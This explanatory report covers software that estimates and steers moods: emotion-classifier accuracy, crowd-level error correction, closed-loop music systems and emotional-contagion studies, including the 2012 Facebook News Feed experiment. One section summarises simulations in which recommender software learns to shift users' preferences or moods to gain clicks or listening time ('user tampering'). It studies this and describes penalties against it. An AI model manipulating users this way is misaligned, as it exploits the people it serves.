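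Researchers often report accuracy as an F1 score. The F1 score for anger combines the share of the model's "angry" labels that are right with the share of angry texts that the model finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the emotions. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) tested current systems on ten sets of social media texts in five languages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 0.706 with no special training. A small model scored 0.717 when trained on texts from the same source, but only 0.553 when trained on a different source. An operator without its own labelled data is therefore better off with a general model. The researchers also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of text. OpenAI's decision model was as accurate as GPT-6 Luna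 and typically took 0.23 seconds per text, compared with Luna's 1.1, which makes it more practical for live monitoring.

Scores vary widely between studies. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis* (2025), four older models scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on emotions. *CMHL* (2026) reports 0.94 for a small specialised model. On conversations, where the meaning of a line depends on what came before, the best results in *Fuzzy Fingerprinting Encoder Pre-trained Language Models for Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) were 0.52 and 0.47. Scores also depend heavily on which texts the researchers include. Piccolo and colleagues used only four emotions and removed texts that had several of them, but a real feed contains many mixed and neutral posts.

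Scores also fall when the correct labels come from the writers themselves. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label 729 of their own social media posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Language models, all now outdated, scored 0.40 against the writers' labels. Human readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. The models matched the writers' labels better than other people did, but still not well. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found similarly poor agreement between participants in customer service chats and outside readers, about 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The readers judged some messages neutral even though the writers said they were annoyed, and a company would particularly want to catch those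 messages.

When a model's word for an emotion differs from the writer's own, the mistake is not always serious. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) hid the emotion words in Reddit posts and asked models to guess them. The dataset contained 251 emotions, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, found the exact word 31% of the time. Three emotion experts then reviewed 213 posts where the best version of the model had clearly disagreed with the writer, without knowing which word was whose. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89. This could mean that the model sometimes described the feeling better than the writer did, or that wrong answers can be as convincing as right ones.

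The test closest to estimating mood asked American service workers to write about how they were feeling and rate their own valence and arousal. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came first overall, which used OpenAI's GPT-5. Its estimates correlated with the workers' ratings at 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal, so they accounted for roughly 44% and 31% of the variation. The workers' texts answered the question "How are you feeling?", which few social media posts do. The best model for predicting how a person's mood would change next used only earlier ratings, not the text.

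### Skips, clicks and dwell time

Streaming services and platforms record what people play, skip, click and linger over. Hasan and Bunescu describe systems that combine this behaviour with the time, place or weather to infer a mood, and rank matching items higher. A service might learn that someone who skips three fast songs late at night usually wants slow ones.

Developers often have no ground truth about mood, so they check whether the person played the next song. But a good prediction of the next song doesn't show that the system has identified the mood. People skip songs because they are sad, because they heard the song yesterday, or because something interrupted them. A company that advertises "mood detection" on this basis may have built only a good predictor of skips. Dwell time is just as ambiguous, since a reader may stay on a post out of delight or horror, or because they have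 stepped away from the screen.

### Felt, expressed and reported mood

What people feel, show and report can all differ. A waiter smiles because the job requires it, and a commuter keeps a straight face because everyone else does. The audience matters online too. *Once More with Feeling*, an analysis of millions of Facebook posts in which users had tagged their own feelings, found that people with larger and more diverse networks of friends shared fewer emotions. An estimate based on posts therefore gives less weight to the feelings of well-connected people and leaves out people who never post.

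Self-reports can also be unreliable, because people may answer politely, misremember or stop paying attention. Hryhoryeva and colleagues note that some of the workers gave the same rating every time. Still, a person's report is usually the best available evidence of how they feel, and other signals need to be checked against it.

Which of the three matters depends on the operator's purpose. An operator who wants passengers to feel better should measure felt mood as well as possible. Expressions may be more useful for predicting whether tension will spread through a hall, because passengers can't react to feelings that others don't show.

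### Crowds, shoppers and audiences

Companies and governments have already used these methods on groups, although the law now limits some uses. In 2024, *Wired* reported on trials at British railway stations, based on documents that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained. Network Rail, which manages the stations, had sent camera images to Amazon's image-recognition software, which can estimate age, sex and emotion. According to the documents, the results could be used to measure passenger satisfaction and increase income from advertising and shops.

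The belief that faces reveal emotions also shaped security work. Barrett and colleagues report that agents of the FBI and the US Transportation Security Administration learned to look for the standard expressions to identify terrorists. Microsoft sold software that it said could detect eight states, including contempt and "neutral", and said that particular expressions communicate these emotions universally. In 2022 it announced that it would withdraw the feature.

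Online shops mostly estimate customers' attitudes toward products rather than their moods. A customer can like a laptop's weight, hate its battery, and still be in an excellent mood. Hasan and Bunescu found that systems that extract such attitudes vastly outnumber those that deal with emotions or moods.

Cinema audiences are a more promising case. A studio that wants to know whether a joke gets a laugh needs only the viewers' expressions, so what each viewer felt matters much less. In 2017, researchers at Disney and several universities described software that had tracked the faces of 3,179 people at 150 showings of nine films.

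### From individual errors to a group estimate

Individual mistakes cancel out in a large crowd when the software overestimates as often as it underestimates, but detectors that sort people into "stressed" and "not stressed" usually make one of these errors more often than the other.

Suppose 100 people in a crowd of 1,000 are stressed, and a detector correctly classifies 80% of the stressed people (its sensitivity) and 80% of the others (its specificity). It flags 80 of the 100 stressed people and, by mistake, 180 of the 900 others. The dashboard therefore shows 26% of the crowd as stressed when the true figure is 10%. Measuring a larger crowd would not reduce this error.

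If the operator knows the error rates, it can correct the total. The flagged share is

flagged = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, that gives (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.10. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It corrects only the total and can't identify which 180 of the 260 people flagged are actually fine.

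The correction also magnifies random error, especially in small groups. With 50 people, 5 of them stressed, the corrected estimate will typically be off by about 9 percentage points even if the detector's mistakes are independent, and it will be negative if the detector flags fewer than 10 people. With 10,000 people, the typical error is below 1 point. A weak detector magnifies the error much more. A detector that flags only the full textbook expression might have a sensitivity of 19%, as in the studies of faces. With a specificity of 90%, the formula then divides by only 0.09, so every point of error in the flagged share becomes 11 points in the estimate. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, the detector is no better than chance and the formula divides by zero.

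When software rates each person's mood on a scale, independent errors largely cancel in a large group's average, but they inflate the spread of the ratings. This makes a fairly united crowd look divided. If people's valence has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the detector's errors have one of 2, the measured standard deviation is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5.

The most serious failure happens when the error rates in the crowd differ from those in the test. Throughout the table below, 10% of people are stressed, and the operator corrects for 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

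| Actual sensitivity | Actual specificity | Flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 26% | 10% |
| 70% | 80% | 25% | 8.3% |
| 80% | 75% | 30.5% | 17.5% |
| 80% | 85% | 21.5% | 2.5% |
| 70% | 85% | 20.5% | 0.8% |

Specificity matters more here because most people are not stressed. Different lighting, a different camera angle or a crowd from another culture could easily change specificity by five points.

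The steering itself could also distort the estimate. Suppose the operator plays cheerful music and people smile along, whether or not they feel any better. The detector then flags fewer people, stressed and unstressed alike, as in the last row. The corrected estimate falls from 10% to 0.8%, and the operator concludes that the music has almost eliminated stress, even if it has only changed people's expressions. To find out whether the music reduced stress, the operator would have to ask a random sample of the crowd how they feel, both with the music and without it.

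## Software that adjusts music and surroundings towards a target mood

To steer a mood, software has to estimate the current mood and predict what would change it. A closed-loop system repeats both steps, whether it controls songs, lights or temperature.

### The loop as an algorithm

An algorithm for the steering loop represents the current mood as m, a pair of numbers for valence and arousal, and the target mood as m*. Each round has six steps.

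1. Estimate the current mood, m.
2. Calculate the gap, m* − m.
3. Set a target for this round, m + α(m* − m), where the step size α is between 0 and 1.
4. Predict the mood that would follow each available stimulus, and choose the one that comes closest to this round's target.
5. Deliver it and estimate the mood again.
6. Compare the new estimate with the prediction, correct the prediction model, and start again.

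The formula in step 3 comes from *MindMelody* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that estimates a listener's mood from brain waves (EEG) and generates music to change it. Suppose a hall of delayed passengers has a valence of 3 and an arousal of 8, the target is 7 and 3, and α is 0.25. In the first round, the system aims for 4 and 6.75. If every round reaches its intermediate target, about 24% of the original gap remains after five rounds.

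Music therapists often begin with music that matches the patient's mood and then change the music gradually, which they call the ISO principle. In *Development and Evaluation of Individualized Music Therapy for Common Mental Disorders*, a trial protocol, the music for patients with depression or anxiety goes from calm and sad to warm, then cheerful, then relaxed.

Small steps also protect against the effects of delay. A room takes time to warm up and people take time to react, so a system often acts on an old reading. The table shows the gap between a crowd's arousal and the target in each round, if arousal starts 4 points too high and the reading is always one round old.

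| Step size | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| α = 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

With the full step, the system goes on calming people who are already calm enough, then rouses them again, and never settles.

Step 4 is the hardest, because it requires knowing what difference a stimulus makes. *Affective Music Recommendation* (Chan, Bannister and colleagues, 2026) describes a prediction model built for LUCID, a Canadian company whose apps serve older people, many of them with dementia, and ordinary users who want music for energy, focus, calm or sleep. The model learned from 57,822 song plays by 939 users, who reported their valence and arousal before each session and often afterwards. For people whose data it had not been trained on, it accounted for 43% of the variation in valence after a session and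 38% of the variation in arousal.

Most of that accuracy came from the listener's history. The figures fell to 4% and 5% without it, but stayed almost the same, at 40% and 38%, when the model wasn't given the song the system was about to recommend. The model can therefore predict fairly well how a person will feel, but there is little evidence that it can identify which song would make them feel better. One reason may be that users reported their mood once per session, which makes the effect of any single song hard to detect.

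### One stimulus for several people

In a shared room, the system has to choose one stimulus for people who react differently. The average rule picks the stimulus with the highest average predicted mood. Wu and colleagues note that researchers usually summarise a group's mood by its average too. The "least misery" rule picks the stimulus with the highest predicted mood for whoever would be unhappiest under it.

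In an invented example, a system predicts how pleasant three people would feel, from 0 to 10.

| Stimulus | Ana | Ben | Cara | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 4 |
| Dance music | 9 | 8 | 2 | 6.3 | 2 |
| Soft jazz | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 |

The average rule picks dance music, which leaves Cara worse off than silence would. The least-misery rule picks jazz, which is 3 points better for Cara than dance music but 3 points worse for Ana and 2 points worse for Ben. An operator can also blend the rules by scoring each option as w × average + (1 − w) × lowest. Dance music then wins only if w is above about 0.82.

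The average rule suits a party that Cara can leave better than a waiting room where she has to stay. It also gets harder to defend over a long evening, because it would play dance music every time and Cara would always lose out. A system that tracked how each person had fared so far could give her a turn.

Least misery lets people get their way by exaggerating. If Ana claims that jazz and silence would both put her at 0, the rule picks dance music, the worst option for Cara. The rule also works badly in crowds, because the lowest estimate is often the one with the largest error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the worst underestimate among 1,000 people will typically be about 6.5 points. Averaging the lowest tenth of the estimates would make the choice less sensitive to a single error.

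### When the reward is something other than mood

LUCID's system scores each song with a weighted sum of four predictions:

score = λr × rating + λe × engagement + λv × valence + λa × arousal

Engagement is the fraction of the song the listener plays, and each weight can range from −1 to 1. Chan and colleagues gave valence and arousal a weight of 0.5 each and the other two a weight of 0. Compared with a recommender that imitated the company's existing system, the resulting recommender raised predicted valence by 4.0% and arousal by 3.7%, but lowered engagement by 5.2% and ratings by 4.2%.

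In this simulation, the songs that most improved people's mood were not quite the ones they listened to longest. A company that cared more about listening time could change the four weights, and users would see the same app. Even weights that refer only to mood can be wrong for some users. Some people open the app to fall asleep, but Chan and colleagues tested a version that rewarded higher arousal for everyone. They leave adapting the weights to each user's aim for future work.

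A system can also learn to use mood when its reward doesn't mention mood at all. Suppose a streaming service rewards its software for minutes of listening. After an upbeat song, a certain kind of listener plays 4 minutes of it and then listens for another 20. After a sad song, they play only 3 minutes of it but stay for another 30. The software maximises

total = minutes now + γ × minutes later

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much the future counts. If γ is 0, the software picks the upbeat song. If γ is above 0.1, it picks the sad one. To do so, it needs only data showing that certain songs come before longer sessions.

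The same process can improve people's mood. If happy shoppers buy more, software that maximises sales will tend to cheer them up, but it would tend to steer them towards a different mood if that were more profitable.

### How software can learn to change its users

Rewarding software only for a short-term result, such as the next click, does not always stop it from changing how the user will behave later, even though it gains nothing from doing so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using a game in which software chooses to cooperate or defect in each round. Cooperating loses half a point in the current round and earns a full point in the next. They trained the software to maximise only the current round's score, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

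They then added an outer loop that trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the software often learned to cooperate. The reward had not changed, but copies that had cooperated earlier were benefiting by the time the outer loop compared them, so they scored well. Even without an outer loop, one simple learning method cooperated most of the time in three of five runs, because its past and present choices tended to match.

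In a simulated news service, the outer loop helped the recommender become accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the copies between environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

Companies can create an outer optimization loop by hand. If a shop chain tries ten versions of its music software for a month and keeps the one with the highest sales, it selects for anything that raised sales over that month, including changes in customers' mood. This happens even if each version optimizes only for the next purchase.

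Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated software that plans further ahead. It recommended 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. The researchers assumed that posts from the opposing side make people more loyal to their own. The software first tested left-wing users' preferences, then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half showed them left-wing posts to collect clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to shift centrists, because it couldn't.

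Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for software exploiting its influence on users' preferences. They test for it by asking whether the software would have made different recommendations if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. A version for mood would ask whether the software would have chosen a different playlist if songs couldn't change how people feel. The answer would be yes for a meditation app, which is designed to change how people feel, so the test can detect that software exploits its influence but can't show that the influence is wrong.

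In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how much such influence might harm users. They simulated people whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect to see, and gave each recommender three scores, based on the tastes people had at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

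| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Looking ahead raised engagement, the first score, by 31%, but the recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The penalty largely fixed this but lost about 30% of the engagement. An operator could penalise changes in mood in the same way, but would first have to measure mood, which few services do.

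### How far the simulations carry over

None of these simulations included mood, and in all of them the researchers built in the influence on users, as Krueger and colleagues stress about their news service. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which shifting users' tastes would benefit the recommender, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call their environment highly abstracted. In the political simulation, a crude recommender that did not rely on tampering got about as many clicks, so tampering may bring little extra benefit even when software learns to do it.

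The simulations show that if stimuli change people, and changed people bring in more reward, capable software can discover this and use it. Whether that happens with mood depends partly on how much data the software has. A trial with two equal groups needs about 16/d² people in each to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.2 on listening time or spending therefore takes about 400 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.02 takes about 40,000. A single shop is unlikely ever to detect the smaller effect, but a large streaming service could easily do so.

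Moods also change faster than political views. The benefit of changing a mood can come within the same session, so software doesn't have to predict as far ahead to gain from it. But moods soon fade, so the benefit of each change is brief.

Some services already train software to look ahead. *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, developed at Spotify. According to Chan and colleagues, its simulated feedback correlated with results from studies with real users. This suggests simulators can predict listening behaviour, but this one did not model mood. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

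### Systems in use

The streaming service Deezer asks users to choose a mood instead of estimating it. Its Flow Moods feature, released in 2021, offers six choices: Chill, Focus, Melancholy, Motivation, Party, and You & Me. Bontempelli, Chapus and colleagues explain in *Flow Moods* (2022) that Deezer's music experts labelled thousands of songs as fitting or not fitting each mood. Software trained on these labels then scored millions of other songs by their sound. When a user picks a mood, the feature finds songs close to the user's taste and removes those that score too low for that mood.

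Flow Moods chooses music to fit a target mood but doesn't check whether the user reaches it. Bontempelli and colleagues report, without giving figures, that a larger share of users now listen through Flow, but they don't report how anyone felt. The target isn't always pleasant, since Deezer offers Melancholy to people who want a good cry. As a by-product, the company learns which moods its users ask for each day. Requests for Party rise on Fridays and at weekends, for example, and requests for Focus rise on weekdays. *Text2Playlist* (Delcluze et al., 2025) describes a later tool that builds a playlist from whatever idea the user types.

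Shops and hotels can buy background music from companies such as Mood Media, which took over Muzak in 2011. A chain can schedule music by branch and time of day, and software can help choose the tracks. Most of what these companies publish is marketing. No public trial seems to have shown that such software improves customers' mood more than a fixed playlist does.

Generative systems compose new music instead of choosing recordings. In a test of *AffectMachine-Pop* (2025), which composes pop music in real time, the settings for valence and arousal accounted for 93% and 86% of the variation in listeners' average ratings. But listeners rated the emotion the music expressed, which can differ from what they feel, since people can enjoy sad music. The system's developers had not yet tested whether the music made anyone feel the emotion it expressed.

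Other systems respond to the listener's body. Marjolein van der Zwaag's thesis, *Music directs your mood*, describes a player that uses physiological signals to choose songs that move listeners towards a mood they have picked. A 2012 University of Groningen news item, *Affective music player is perfect DJ*, suggests that the player could make drivers less aggressive. *AI-Based Affective Music Generation Systems* (2023) reviews systems that compose music in response to brain waves. Most listeners using one of these systems learned to control the music and bring about the target emotion in themselves.

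Mood-adaptive workplaces are mostly still proposals. Wu and colleagues interviewed 26 people from eight university work groups about such a workplace, without building one. Some interviewees already had automatic curtains and lights, and found that these interrupted meetings and caused conflicts between colleagues who wanted different amounts of light. They suggested separate lighting zones instead of one setting for everyone. One interviewee wanted the system to show why the curtains were moving.

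Participants were open to rooms that could sense the general mood, but many did not want to share their heart rate or let a supervisor see that they were upset. One said the environment "shouldn't force interactions or mood changes". Some found it hard to distinguish their own mood from the group's, so even asking people directly may not give a clear answer.

### Does adaptive choice beat a fixed playlist?

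There are few good trials. *Artificial intelligence-generated and algorithmically personalized music interventions* (Jin, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, with a median of 22 participants. Only eight had a comparison that could separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of hearing music, and all eight favoured the algorithm. If each result were a coin toss, this would happen once in 256 times, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But publication bias may have contributed, and people may feel better because they expect personalised music to work. None of the 21 studies measured those expectations or hid from participants which treatment they received, and nobody has independently replicated any specific finding.

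The eight studies also tested different things. In one, people who controlled sounds with their brain waves produced more alpha waves, a brain rhythm, than people who got random feedback, but producing more alpha waves is not the same as feeling better. In another, music made from a person's brain waves protected them from induced anxiety, while their favourite music did not. The brain-wave music was fixed in advance, so the study supports personalising music but not continuously adjusting it. Jin left out studies that relied only on people's reports of how they felt, so the review may have missed some of the most direct evidence about mood.

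Zhang and colleagues compared their full closed-loop system with a playlist chosen by people, and each participant tried both. Valence rose by 0.22 with the adaptive system and by 0.18 with the playlist. Participants rated the adaptive music as slightly more helpful (4.18 against 4.01 out of 5) but less natural. Zhang and colleagues give neither the number of participants nor a significance test for the difference. They also estimated valence from brain waves, the same signal that controlled the music, so the system may have become better at changing its own readings without improving how people felt.

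A better test would give each person in the comparison group a playlist that the system had made for somebody else. Both groups would then hear the same songs, but the system would adjust the music to the listener in only one group. Researchers would then ask everyone how they felt. To detect an effect of 0.2, about the size of music's average effect on pleasure in shops, they would need around 400 people in each group. A trial of music for shared rooms would have to be larger still, because it would need hundreds of rooms.

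## How moods spread between people, and the Facebook experiment

Emotional contagion occurs when a person picks up a feeling from someone else's expression of it. An operator who changes one person's mood with music or a post may therefore also change the moods of people who never heard or saw it. But people in the same place often feel alike for other reasons. When passengers groan at the announcement of a delay, each may be reacting to the delay and not to the others.

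### Mimicry, appraisal and norms

The best-known explanation of contagion is mimicry, in which people automatically copy each other's expressions, posture and tone of voice, and feedback from their own face and body makes them feel some of the same emotion. The evidence that copying an expression changes how people feel is mixed. In 2022 the Many Smiles Collaboration, which tested nearly 3,900 people in 19 countries, found that people felt slightly happier after copying a smile. Holding a pen between the teeth, which produces a smile without the person intending one, had no clear effect.

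People also use each other's feelings as information, which psychologists call social appraisal. Someone who smells smoke and sees calm faces will probably stay calm. *Inter-City Emotional Synchrony Is Conditional on Mobility Patterns* explains that people who see an emotional expression are likely to adopt the view of events that goes with it. *The Ripple Effect* (Barsade, 2002) describes a related process in which people compare their mood with others' and respond in whatever way seems appropriate.

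Groups also have norms about which feelings members should show. Bartel and Saavedra studied meetings of 70 work groups and found that moods converged more in groups with stable membership, norms about managing moods, and members who depended on each other. However, norms can lead members to show similar moods that they don't all feel.

Mimicry needs a face, a body or a voice, so it can work in a shop but not through a written post. A post can still spread feelings by influencing how readers appraise a situation. Readers can also pick up its emotional language just by following a norm, without feeling the emotion.

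### An actor in the group

Barsade's experiment is the classic test of contagion in groups. She put 94 business students into 29 small groups and added a drama student to each, without telling the others he was an actor. Each group played a salary committee with 30 minutes to divide a pot of bonus money. Every member argued for one employee, and nobody would get a bonus if the group failed to agree.

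The actor always spoke first and gave the same speech in one of four moods: cheerful enthusiasm, serene warmth, hostile irritability or depressed sluggishness. Participants rated their own mood before and after the exercise. Trained observers also rated participants' moods every two minutes from video, without seeing the actor or knowing what the study was about.

On a nine-point scale, participants' mood improved by 0.41 with a pleasant actor and worsened by 0.26 with an unpleasant one. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, much larger than the average effect of music in shops. The observers' ratings differed more, by about 0.8 standard deviations. Barsade had predicted that unpleasant moods would spread more than pleasant ones, and energetic moods more than quiet ones, but neither prediction held.

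Because the groups were assigned to moods at random, the actor must have caused the difference. It is less clear that the participants caught his mood, since a hostile colleague is unpleasant to deal with and they may have reacted to how he treated them. The same actor played every part, so the size of the effect may also depend on his acting ability.

Participants in the experiment whose mood improved more also cooperated more, and groups in better moods had less conflict. People often cite the experiment as proof that good moods make groups cooperate, but participants may have felt better because the negotiation was going well. The moods they ended up in were not randomly assigned, and the actor's mood had almost no relationship with how cooperative participants rated themselves or each other (correlations of 0.09 and −0.06).

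### Why friends' moods match

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually can't plant an actor, so they look for similar moods among people who know each other. The best-known example is *Dynamic spread of happiness in a large social network* (Fowler and Christakis, 2008), which used data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running Massachusetts health study that had recorded participants' relatives, friends, neighbours and co-workers. Fowler and Christakis followed 4,739 people from 1983 to 2003 and counted someone as happy if they gave the highest answer to all four questions about the previous week, such as how often they had enjoyed life.

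People were 15% more likely to be happy if someone directly connected to them was happy. The figure was 10% for friends of friends and 6% for friends of friends of friends. When a friend who lived within a mile became happy, a person's chance of being happy rose by 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 57%. Co-workers had no effect. The examinations were years apart, so if happiness did spread, it was probably something more lasting than a mood.

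Homophily and environmental confounding could also produce this pattern, and *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes both as nearly ubiquitous in this kind of research. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to become friends. Environmental confounding happens when people who know each other are exposed to the same things, such as a factory closure that makes a whole street miserable.

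Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? If Joey and his friend Ian both jump, Joey might have inspired Ian. But they might have become friends because both like jumping off bridges, or because both like roller coasters and other thrills, or they might both be jumping because the bridge is collapsing.

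They then prove that observation alone can't separate contagion from homophily based on a trait that nobody measured. Suppose the trait is a cheerful temperament:

Joey's mood yesterday ← Joey's temperament → friendship ← Ian's temperament → Ian's mood today

Joey's good mood is evidence that he has a cheerful temperament. Since cheerful people befriend each other, it is also evidence that his friend Ian has one. Joey's mood therefore predicts Ian's even if the two never influence each other. Following more people for longer doesn't solve this problem. To distinguish influence from shared temperament, researchers have to measure temperament, make strong assumptions about how it works, or find some way to run an experiment.

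Fowler and Christakis had tried to account for both explanations. They controlled for each friend's earlier happiness to allow for homophily. To rule out a shared environment, they used the fact that one person may name another as a friend without being named back. A factory closure should affect both people equally, no matter who named whom. But people seemed to respond more to friends they had named (25%) than to people who had named them (12%), and most of all when each had named the other (63%).

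In *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis* (2010), the mathematician Russell Lyons objected that these differences could be due to chance. The confidence interval for the 25% runs from 1% to 57%, and the one for the 12% from −13% to 47%, so each estimate lies well inside the other's interval. Even a real difference would not prove that friends influence each other. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence between people, and one-sided friendships still produced unequal associations.

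Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, applied similar methods to things that friends can't plausibly pass on. Among American teenagers, having a friend 10 centimetres taller predicted about 2 extra centimetres of height. After they adjusted for shared environments, the apparent effects shrank and were not statistically significant. The height result matters most, because the estimates for acne and headaches were too uncertain to rule out no effect even before the adjustment. Christakis and Fowler made a similar point about insignificant results in their reply to these critics, and O'Malley (2012), in *The analysis of social network data*, notes that the pair later published a detailed defence of their methods. Happiness may still spread as they describe, but the Framingham data can't show that it does.

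### Rain as a natural experiment

Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used rain to get around the problem without planting anyone. Rain makes people's posts slightly gloomier, and people's moods don't cause rain. If Chicagoans' friends in dry Phoenix post gloomier messages when it rains in Chicago, neither similar temperaments nor shared weather can explain the timing.

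They applied this idea, which economists call an instrumental variable, to English-speaking Facebook users in the 100 largest American cities over 1,180 days.

1. They counted the share of posts in each city that contained positive or negative words.
2. They estimated how much rain changed those shares. A rainy day reduced positive posts by 1.19% and increased negative ones by 1.16%.
3. They used only this rain-driven part of the change to predict what friends posted in cities where it was dry.

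Each additional positive post led to 1.75 more positive posts among the writer's friends, and each additional negative post to 1.29 more negative ones. Coviello and colleagues summarise this as one to two more people affected for each person the rain affected directly. The effect on any single friend is tiny, since 1.75 extra posts spread across 200 friends is less than one per hundred friends.

Tomorrow's rain did not predict today's posts, as expected, and the results hardly changed when the researchers accounted for posts about the weather. But the method assumes that rain in one city affects people elsewhere only through their friends' emotions. A storm that delays flights or keeps people indoors and online could violate that assumption.

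The estimates also look too high. In the model, 1.75 is both the effect of one person on all their friends together and the effect of all a person's friends together on that person. Someone in a dry city whose friends all had rain would therefore change their posts more than those friends did. The study is good evidence that emotional language spreads between cities, but its estimate of how much it spreads is hard to believe.

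### The Facebook experiment

Adam Kramer of Facebook, one of Coviello's co-authors, had meanwhile run a direct experiment. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock changed what 689,003 users saw in their News Feed, the page where Facebook shows people their friends' posts (*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, 2014). The experiment ran from 11 to 18 January 2012. Its stated purpose was to test whether emotional posts are more engaging.

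Facebook already hid many posts, because most people's friends write more than anyone can read. In the experiment, the software also withheld some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each time a user loaded the feed, a post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. It could still appear on another visit, and it stayed on the friend's own page. Direct messages were unaffected.

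A post counted as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word on the LIWC word list. By this measure, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative, so withholding positive posts removed about twice as much of the feed as withholding negative ones. Each group therefore had its own control group, which lost a similar number of posts chosen at random, so that the researchers could tell the effect of a gloomier feed from that of a shorter one. For example, a user who lost 10% of positive posts was comparable to a control user who lost 4.68% of all posts.

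The outcome was the percentage of emotional words in users' own posts that week. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something.

| Posts withheld | Words counted | Change in percentage points | t | Reported P | Reported d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.10 | −5.63 | < 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | 2.71 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | −5.51 | < 0.001 | 0.02 |
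| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | 2.19 | < 0.003 | 0.008 |

The largest change was 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. Users wrote an average of about 200 words that week, so the change amounts to about one fewer positive word for every five people.

Two of the reported numbers can't be right. With samples this large, a t of 2.19 gives a P of about 0.03, not less than 0.003, and 0.03 is weak evidence when the researchers tested four outcomes. A t of 2.71 corresponds to a d of about 0.01, ten times the reported 0.001. The true effects were all very small, but they were all larger than 0.001. Kramer and colleagues use the 0.001 figure in their discussion to argue that even an effect that small would mean hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

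Users in the experiment who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words than their controls, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. This may have been the more useful result for Facebook, which depends on people posting.

### Words and feelings

The experiment assigned people to different feeds at random, so it shows that changing a feed changes the words people post. Kramer and colleagues conclude that friends' emotions "influence our own moods", but they didn't ask anyone how they felt. Kross and colleagues found that emotional words on Facebook are a poor guide to how people feel.

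Several things could change people's words without changing their mood. Users might pick up their friends' vocabulary. They might also follow a norm, such as holding back holiday photos when everyone else seems to be having a bad week. Some posts also respond to other people's news, so a user who doesn't see that a friend's dog has died won't write "so sad about Rex", which contains a negative word.

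Kramer and colleagues answer part of this objection. Copying would explain why people who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words, but not why they used more positive ones. However, the two results of this kind are the weakest in the table, and a norm of posting what suits the general tone would explain them just as well as a change in mood would.

The experiment counts against the popular worry that friends' happy posts make people miserable by comparison. If that were true and showed in people's words, users who saw fewer happy posts should have written more positively, but they wrote slightly less positively. Someone can feel envious and still write "Congratulations!", though, so a study of words can't rule out envy.

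The results also leave out the roughly one in ten users who posted nothing that week. If a gloomy feed made some of them stop posting, the experiment could not measure the effect on their words. The averages don't show whether a few vulnerable users reacted much more strongly than everyone else.

### The consent dispute

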